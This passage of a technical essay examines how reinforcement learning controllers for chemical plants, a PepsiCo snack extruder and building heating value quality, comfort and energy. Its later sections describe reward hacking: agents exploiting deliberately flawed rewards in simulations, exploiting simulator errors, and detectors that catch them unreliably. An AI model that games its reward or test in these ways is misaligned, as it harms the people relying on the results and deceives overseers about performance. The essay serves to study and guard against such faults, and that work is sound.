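| 0.35% | 10.7 t | $1,634 | 0.1% | $1,630 | $1,634 | $1,591 |
| 0.40% | 11.2 t | $1,736 | 2.3% | $1,660 | $1,736 | $972 |
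| 0.45% | 11.6 t | $1,822 | 16% | $1,269 | $1,800 | −$3,714 |
| 0.50% | 12.0 t | $1,896 | 50% | $96 | $96 | −$16,104 |

With a loss of $300 a tonne and a scatter of 0.05, the best target in the table is 0.40%, and the controller lets 2.3% of the product fail because preventing those failures would cost more than the failures themselves. If each failed tonne costs $3,000, perhaps because impure butadiene can spoil a customer's whole batch of rubber, the best target is 0.35% and only about 0.1% fails. The engineers who enter the loss therefore set the failure rate, even if nobody discusses what rate is acceptable.

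Better control reduces the scatter. When the scatter falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the best target moves from 0.40% to 0.45% and the profit rises by about 8%. This is the gain ENEOS describes. In the example, the failure rate also falls, from 2.3% to 0.6%, so the customer gets fewer bad deliveries, although the average delivery is less pure.

This only works if the analyser is right. If it starts to read 0.03 points too low, the controller still receives an average reading of 0.45%, but the true average is 0.48%, and about 16% of the product fails instead of 0.6%. The profit the controller calculates doesn't change. The old margin, which looked wasteful, also covered errors that nobody had measured. An operator who aimed for 0.30% out of habit would have made product with 0.33% impurity, and nobody would have noticed the fault because none of the product would have failed.

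A faulty sensor could have led to slightly warm water at the chiller plants, but in a chemical plant it can force the company to reprocess the product or take it back from a customer. A laboratory can test samples independently of the plant's own analyser, but less often. If it tests once a day, a plant like the one above could make more than 40 tonnes of off-spec product before anyone learns of the fault.

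### A snack extruder

PepsiCo tried RL on Cheetos puffs, whose quality is harder to measure than purity. An extruder makes the puffs by forcing moist cornmeal through a shaped opening, and a blade then cuts the expanding dough into pieces. The operator can change settings such as the amount of water and the cutting speed, and most of them affect several properties of the puff at once.

Before the trial, an operator picked a few puffs off the line at set intervals, checked their shape and bulk density (how much a litre of puffs weighs), and adjusted the machine if something was wrong. Microsoft's *More perfect Cheetos* describes how PepsiCo replaced these checks with a camera system that watches the product almost continuously. A controller trained with Project Bonsai, Microsoft's software for building such systems, reads the measurements and either recommends a change for an operator to approve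 or makes the change itself.

The developers built a simulation of the extruder with help from PepsiCo's engineers and expert operators, and trained the controller in it. The simulation could run a day of production in 30 seconds, so a year would take about three hours. In the pilot plant, the engineers had to make bad puffs on purpose to see whether the controller could bring the product back within its limits. This test is useful, but few other industrial sites could run it, because it would mean deliberately spoiling a tank of butadiene, for example, or overheating a server hall.

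Quality meant keeping several measurements within set ranges, and Microsoft's *Teaching intelligence* lists length, diameter, density and curl. Neither account gives the ranges or the reward, so it is unclear whether the controller received a higher reward for a puff in the middle of the range than for one at the edge, or how the rewards differed between a puff that was too long and one that was too dense.

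Density is a good example of why the ranges exist. If a bag has to hold 40 g of puffs, they take up 0.80 litres at a density of 50 g per litre and 0.89 litres at 45 g per litre, so puffs that are too light may not fit. Sean Eichenlaub, an engineer at PepsiCo, says the consequences of going out of range include packaging problems and discarded product.

Suppose the permitted range is 45 to 55 g per litre and the reward depends only on staying inside it. The immediate reward is then the same at 50 as at 54. But if a new lot of cornmeal raises the density by 2 g per litre, a line running at 54 goes out of range, while one running at 50 stays within it. An RL controller can learn to keep a margin, but the margin will be too small if the cornmeal lots in its simulator vary less than the real ones. Microsoft reports that in early results from the pilot the controller handled changes of cornmeal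 well.

How the software combines the measurements of individual puffs also matters. If it scores the average length, a bag in which half the puffs are 4 cm long and half are 6 cm scores the same as a bag in which every puff is 5 cm long. A camera can measure this variation, but it affects the score only if the reward includes it. The camera cannot measure other qualities, such as crunch. Two settings might produce puffs of the same size and density but different crunch, and a score based on the four listed measurements would be the same for both. PepsiCo may well have tasted the results, but the public accounts do not mention it.

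The contribution of the learning itself is also uncertain. Suppose the extruder makes 500 kg an hour and the operator checks it every half hour. A fault then goes unnoticed for a quarter of an hour on average, which spoils 125 kg. A camera that reveals the fault within a minute limits this to about 8 kg, whether an operator or a controller makes the correction. A fair test would also have given the camera readings to a skilled operator or a conventional controller, but no such comparison is public.

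The accounts do not quote any operator on the controller's behaviour. Jayson Stemmler, a project manager at PepsiCo's contractor Neal Analytics, told Microsoft that the system reveals relationships that "might not be intuitive to operators", but he gives no example. He also says that it could capture the best operators' skill and apply it elsewhere, which would make its behaviour familiar to them. Microsoft's accounts differ on the controller's level of skill. The blog post compares its experience to that of PepsiCo's best operators, while the paper describes it as certified to work as a "medium expert operator".

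The controller's confirmed use was in a pilot plant at PepsiCo's site in Plano, Texas, where the developers certified it in late 2020. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that a production plant would soon follow. Fractal (2024), an analytics company and vendor, later described the results "once deployed" but did not say where, so it remains unclear from its account whether a production line uses the controller.

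Fractal calls the system a yield optimiser, whereas Microsoft writes mainly about keeping the puffs within their ranges. The two goals overlap, because discarded puffs reduce the yield. They conflict when a setting turns slightly more cornmeal into acceptable puffs but makes all of them a little worse. Only a controller that optimises yield, rather than closeness to the ideal puff, will choose that setting.

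### An hour of discomfort for ten cents

A snack company can find out what a discarded kilogram costs. Comfort has no market price, so engineers who want to weigh it against energy have to assign it a value themselves. The chiller project made comfort a constraint instead, but much of the research on individual rooms and buildings includes it in the reward.

The usual measure comes from experiments in which people rated how warm or cold they felt. A formula predicts their average vote, $v$, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), using the air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. A second formula converts it into the percentage of people likely to be dissatisfied:

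$$D=100-95\,e^{-0.03353v^4-0.2179v^2}$$

Fanger's comfort model predicts that 5% of occupants will be dissatisfied even when the predicted average vote is 0, or neutral. This rises to about 10% at +0.5 or −0.5 and about 26% at +1 or −1. Most buildings have sensors for air temperature and perhaps humidity, so the software uses assumed values for the other inputs, such as clothing. If the assumed clothing includes a jumper, the software will rate a cool room as comfortable even when the people in it are wearing shirts.

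A hypothetical office holds 100 people on a winter day. Its score is the heating power plus a weight for each percentage point of dissatisfied people, and a lower score is better.

| Temperature | Heating power | People dissatisfied | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 0.8 | Score, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 40 kW | 17 | 48.5 | 53.6 | 65.5 |
| 21 °C | 44 kW | 10 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
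| 22 °C | 48 kW | 6 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

All three weights look reasonable, but each leads to a different temperature. Converting them into money makes them easier to judge. If heat costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a weight of 0.5 values one person's discomfort at 10 cents an hour, and a weight of 1.5 values it at 30 cents. Suppose an employee costs the company $40 an hour and works 1% more slowly when cold. The company then loses 40 cents an hour for each cold employee, so even the highest weight in the table is too low. The building's energy savings may still look impressive, because the electricity bill doesn't include the lost work.

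### Trials in occupied buildings

Learned controllers saved energy in two early trials in real offices. In one, described in *Whole building energy model for HVAC optimal control*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in a calibrated simulation and then used it to run an office building's radiant heating. They report that it reduced heating demand by 16.7% compared with the old rules, with a probability of more than 95%.

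Chen, Cai and Bergés (2019) tested *Gnu-RL*, a controller that first learned to imitate the existing one from its records, so it behaved sensibly from the start. It then ran the air conditioning of a conference room for three weeks and improved with experience. It used 16.7% less cooling than the existing controller and kept the temperature closer to its setpoint.

The second result matters because a controller can save energy by letting the room drift from the temperature people want. Gnu-RL's objective combines energy use with the squared distance from the setpoint, so a two-degree error counts four times as much as a one-degree error. The room temperature tracked the setpoint better while cooling fell, so the saving probably did not reduce comfort as the objective defined it. The old controller may have cooled the room more than necessary.

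This definition of comfort is narrow. The setpoint is one person's estimate of what everyone wants, and squaring the distance from it penalises a room that is a degree too warm as much as one that is a degree too cold. The definition also leaves out stale air, draughts, noise and direct sun on a desk by the window. Three weeks in one conference room, which people use for an hour or two at a time, are weak evidence about comfort in an office where they sit all day.

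Energy savings are hard to compare without accounting for comfort. In a 2025 test on the heat pump of an occupied house, Mulayim and colleagues found that RL saved slightly more energy than model predictive control (MPC) but caused somewhat more discomfort. When they adjusted the savings for the comfort each controller provided, MPC did better.

Different comfort weights may also help explain the inconsistent savings across field deployments that *Building2Building* mentions. Two projects that install the same controller in identical offices will report different savings if one weights comfort three times as heavily as the other, even though both figures are correct.

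### Market prices, quality limits and chosen weights

The butadiene unit, the extruder and the offices show three ways to value something other than energy. They differ in who sets the value and how anyone would find out if it were wrong.

| Value | Who decides it | Typical error | How the error might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, as for butadiene and steam | Buyers and sellers | The software uses an old price or leaves out a cost | The accounts do not match the predicted profit |
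| Quality limit, as for purity or puff density | The customer or the manufacturer | The sensor is wrong or the limit misses something customers care about | Laboratory tests, returns and complaints |
| Comfort weight | Usually the engineers who write the reward | Discomfort is priced too low or measured badly | Complaints, if occupants make them and someone connects them to the controller |

Market prices are the easiest to check, but they can change a plant's behaviour in unintended ways. In the invented chemical unit, suppose the margin falls from $200 to $100 a tonne while the loss on an off-spec tonne stays at $300. With a scatter of 0.05 percentage points, the best impurity target moves from 0.40% to 0.35%, and the share of off-spec product drops from 2.3% to about 0.1%. When the market recovers, the controller returns to the less pure product. It follows the prices correctly each time,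 but a customer would see only that quality got worse when demand was high, and an operator might suspect a fault.

Prices also apply only to the next tonne that the company can sell. If the storage tank is nearly full, extra product may be worth nothing until a ship arrives. A controller that still counts $200 for each tonne will keep running at full output and fill the tank. Engineers can constrain the tank level, or lower the price used in the score as the tank fills.

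With a quality limit, engineers do not have to assign a value to every small difference in purity. But no plant can guarantee that every tonne will pass, so somebody still has to decide how much production to give up to prevent one failure. If the company instead sets a maximum failure rate of 0.1%, the controller can no longer produce more bad product whenever margins rise. This kind of limit is called a chance constraint, and it can be written into a customer's contract.

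No market or contract sets the weight given to comfort. Occupants who are slightly cold may put on a jumper or bring a heater from home, and if the heater's electricity is metered separately, the controller's score will not include it. The engineers could make the weight easier to question by stating it in money per person per hour. A building manager who would overlook a coefficient of 0.5 might well object to a specification that valued an employee's discomfort at 10 cents an hour.

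## When an unexpected strategy is a fault

Almost every controller described so far saved energy, kept roughly within its limits and satisfied the company that reported on it. A limited search found no public account of an operator withdrawing a learned controller because the controller had exploited its objective or damaged equipment. This is weak evidence that such failures do not happen, because companies have little reason to publish them.

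Selective publication could hide most failures. Suppose 100 plants try a learned controller and it works at 60 of them. If companies report two-thirds of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, the public sees 40 successes and 2 failures, a success rate of about 95% instead of 60%.

Nobody appears to have measured this bias for plant controllers, but researchers in other areas of machine learning have noticed something similar. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. Most had not been published before, because researchers usually share such stories informally. In building control, few controllers run in the field, so few field failures can occur. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the reinforcement learning (RL) studies had reached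 a real building.

### Complaints in a house at 18 °C

In a field trial in an Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues let their learned controller set the thermostat for a month in winter, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The controller kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, compared with 19.9 °C under the old settings. Its energy saving was 20.9%, but this fell to 8.0% when the researchers compared days with the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. By these estimates, more than half of the saving came from keeping the house colder.

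The researchers say the controller let the house get cold because its reward priced discomfort at $3 per hour for each degree below the preferred temperature. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Keeping the house one degree warmer took about 5 kWh a day, which costs roughly 3 cents an hour if electricity is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The reward also included a charge for peak power, but a discomfort price about a hundred times the cost of heating should still have kept the house warm.

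More likely, the controller had not finished learning. It planned with a simpler internal cost formula, which it adjusted once a day to match the reward. The formula initially gave temperature almost no weight, and that weight was still rising when the trial ended. If this explanation is right, the controller was failing to maximise its reward rather than gaming it.

Two of the complaints were instead caused by a wrong target temperature. On both occasions, the controller had met its target of 18 °C, which the occupants had requested for that time.

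### Four ways to get a good score and a bad result

A controller trained in a simulator can learn to rely on the simulator's errors. This may have happened at the heating and power plant, where the controller beat the existing rules in simulation but had slightly higher running costs in reality, although nobody traced the extra cost to a particular error. In the Indiana house, the controller's model of the building came to predict that sunshine would cool it. A controller with this error might turn up the heating before a sunny afternoon, though the researchers do not report that this one did.

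*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better on the real system. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the controller can choose from a large set of policies. It also calculates how far ahead a controller can plan while keeping the problem within a chosen tolerance. The 15-minute horizon at the chiller plants was too short to show wear, but it helped limit this problem.

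Sensor errors can make a bad result look good, as the 47 °F setpoint might have done, even when the controller's model fits the data perfectly. In the house, the controller measured the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller predicted, which distorted the data it learned from. Lost internet messages could also distort the data by making the software record a command that the thermostat never received.

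*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simple experiment with a false reward in a simulated box-moving task. One cell gives five undeserved points whenever the agent presses it. The agent can score highest by pressing it repeatedly, which moves the box the wrong way. An energy meter that read too low whenever a certain pump was running would create the same incentive in a plant.

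Third, a strategy can be a fault because it does harm that the reward does not count. In one simulation of a cooling plant, the controller switched chillers on and off every five minutes because the reward did not count the damage. A controller can also shift its load onto another unit. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states the general problem in its title, and heat passing between rooms could be one cause. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kW through its outer wall and 0.2 kW through its inner walls for each degree it is warmer than the other side. Making it 2 °C cooler in winter saves 0.6 kW on its own heater, but the neighbouring rooms need 0.4 kW more, so the building saves only 0.2 kW.

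If a power grid controller loses a point for every hour of operation and 20 points for a blackout that ends the run, it scores −100 by keeping the grid going for 100 hours and −20 by causing a blackout immediately. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that a reward with heavy penalties could teach an agent to crash the grid early, and it uses a mostly positive reward to avoid this. The paper describes early crashing as a design risk and does not report that an agent did it.

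Finally, a controller may stay within limits that are too loose. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) found in simulations that saving power meant running close to the comfort limits. In the data centre simulation, one controller often exceeded the upper limit, but by less than 0.7 °C. A loose limit may do no harm for years under old rules that never approach it. But if a controller saves energy by running close to an upper temperature limit that is 2 °C too high, the room can become 2 °C too warm.

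### Nine rewards that were wrong on purpose

Because plants publish so few failures, the best evidence about wrong rewards comes from simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and then scored them on what the researchers actually wanted. The tasks were road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. The rewards had three kinds of error, all of which could occur in a cooling plant:

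| Error | Example from the experiments | Equivalent in a cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too low a price on discomfort |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of travel time | PUE instead of total energy |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | Energy measured only at the chiller |

In one traffic task, agents controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and received a reward for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and 2 are waiting to join. If the 2 merge, they might travel at 20 metres per second and the other 18 at 25, for an average of 24.5. If the 2 stop and the others speed up to 30, the average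 rises to 27, but two drivers never reach their destinations.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, but also tested longer training, finer control and better observations. More capable agents often, but not always, exploited the flawed rewards more. The true score fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. In the video game, larger networks usually did better on both the flawed reward and the true score. Some agents there also exploited a simulator bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level.

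The researchers chose rewards they knew were wrong, so the five failures in nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the "true" goals are debatable. In the insulin task, the reward measured the risk to the patient's health, while the true goal was to reduce the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, a result many patients would prefer if they could afford it.

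The sudden changes are the most worrying result for plants. A company might run a controller safely for years, then install a larger network or let it make finer valve adjustments. Even with the same reward, the old controller's safety record would be a poor guide to the new one's behaviour.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the written objective, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected total under the objective people really have. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

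$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

In plain words, changing from one policy to the other raises the score but makes the result worse.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. It scores some good results the same as better ones, but never ranks a worse result above a better one.

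Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the controller can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or if one of the two rates all policies equally. Useful exceptions exist when the controller chooses from a finite list of policies, apart from a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later identified. Limiting a plant controller's commands can reduce the harm it does but generally doesn't avoid the problem, because the controller can still mix the remaining commands at random.

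The definition is very strict because it counts a reward as hackable even if training would never lead to the worse policy, so engineers cannot use it to identify which rewards are dangerous in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, in which reward hacking occurs when the trained policy does worse on the true objective than a chosen base policy. In a plant, the baseline controller is the natural base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar definition and proves that, under its assumptions, its corrected reward does not lead to reward hacking by that definition.

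### Rewards written by language models

Writing a good reward is slow, and researchers have started using language models to do it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system that reads a description of the machine and the task, then writes and tests candidate rewards. It also uses the description to choose how to measure success. The average candidate fails, so the system has to run several times to find a good one.

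A reward and a test based on the same description can share its omissions. If an engineer describes a cooling plant without mentioning valve wear, the language model may leave wear out of both. The best candidate would then pass a test that ignores valve wear, as its reward does.

Another system, Eureka, uses GPT-4 to write rewards and compares hundreds of them in simulation, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). Choosing the best one may favour a reward whose controller happens to exploit an error in the simulator. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model instead revises a reward using diagnostic information from training. This may help when a controller fails to learn, but the diagnostics cannot reveal harm that nobody measures. None of these experiments involved a working plant.

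### Which check catches which fault?

No single check covers all four routes.

| Check | Simulator error | Sensor error | Unscored cost | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical explanation | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Second sensor | No | Yes, if it is independent | No | No |
| Monitoring side effects | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if someone chose the right measurement | Sometimes |
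| Widening limits in stages | Yes | Rarely | Only if the harm appears quickly | Yes, if someone notices the harm |
| Comparison with the baseline | Yes | Only with independent meters | Only if the comparison includes the cost | Sometimes |

Asking for a physical explanation works well when a simulator has the physics wrong, because an engineer can see at once that sunshine should not cool a house. This is also the strongest argument for sending unexplained behaviour back for retraining, as the engineers at Yokkaichi did. But a setpoint that compensates for a faulty sensor can have a sensible explanation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests testing whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce behaviour that looks impossible. If it can, the simulator is probably at fault.

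Developers can also test a controller in several versions of the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a controller on buildings with different thermal properties, including worse insulation. Temperatures missed the comfort range by about 0.1 °C on average in most versions, and by up to about 0.5 °C in the worst. This shows that the controller could cope with the errors the researchers had thought of, but it is weaker evidence that the controller could cope with other errors.

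To find costs that the reward leaves out, engineers need to measure them separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording real performance separately from the training reward. In a plant, this could include valve movements, machine starts, water use and neighbouring units' energy use. If a valve made 200 movements a day under the old rules and makes 2,000 under the new controller, engineers should find out why before the valve wears out.

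Widening the limits in stages is like first trying a smaller version of an unusual valve move. It would reveal many simulator errors, but not corrosion that takes a year to appear.

Comparing a controller with the baseline is useful only if the comparison includes everything that matters. In the house trial, adjusting for indoor temperature put model predictive control (MPC) ahead of the learned controller (11.3% against 8.0%), but the difference was within the margin of error.

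Automating the comparison is harder. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than a good one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. In a plant, such a detector would also flag valuable new strategies, much as the boiler score based on agreement with experts counted them as errors.

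### Testing with a hidden plan

Assurance methods organise these checks into an argument that a system is safe enough. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, AMLAS-RL. Developers define the system's safety needs, turn them into requirements for the learned part, plan the training and tests, train the controller, verify it independently and test it in the complete system. If any of these six stages fails, they go back to an earlier one.

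AMLAS-RL's most useful feature for a plant is that a separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the controller to pass those tests. At Yokkaichi, the companies assessed their own work under a guideline they had helped to write. AMLAS-RL also calls for a log of the events before each failure, which could show how a series of ordinary valve movements led to a bad result.

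Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle, not a plant. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of runs, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of runs.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random runs | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
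| Verifiers' 250 runs starting near an obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed when the verifiers made it start near an obstacle. This is a good reason to test difficult situations separately, since random tests may include too few of them to affect the average.

The demonstration also shows how easily mistakes enter a specification. The requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the tests report the average, so many runs could have exceeded the limit even when the average was 16. The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but software that checked the printed formulas would enforce the wrong rule.

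### Do interlocks make these faults harmless?

Control engineers can reply that most such faults would be costly but not dangerous. If the learned controller can choose only from a narrow range of settings, and independent interlocks shut the equipment down before it reaches a dangerous state, a bad reward may waste energy or spoil some product but should not cause an explosion. The Japanese plant-safety guideline follows similar reasoning when it makes independent emergency systems the main protection.

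The few known failures support this view. In the Indiana house, a fixed rule prevented the controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. The rule protected the occupants from dangerous cold but did not prevent the discomfort they complained of at 18 °C, because engineers had set the limit for safety, not comfort.

An interlock gives less protection if it uses the same sensor as the controller. A temperature sensor that reads too low can make the controller overheat a vessel and also keep the interlock from tripping. Even when the interlock works, shutting down is not always safe. It may prevent an accident in a chemical unit, but a data hall needs continuous cooling, and stopping it can cause an accident.

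A learned controller may also make the plant rely on its interlocks more often. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once every ten years, the interlock will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a new controller saves energy by running closer to the limit, and the plant now needs the same interlock once a year, the risk is ten times higher, or about one accident in 100 years.

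Wear can also make a costly fault dangerous. If a controller moves a valve constantly and the interlock depends on the same valve, the valve may not close in an emergency. Engineers can reduce these risks by giving the interlock its own sensor and valve, testing both regularly, and treating an increase in shutdowns as a reason to switch the learned controller off.
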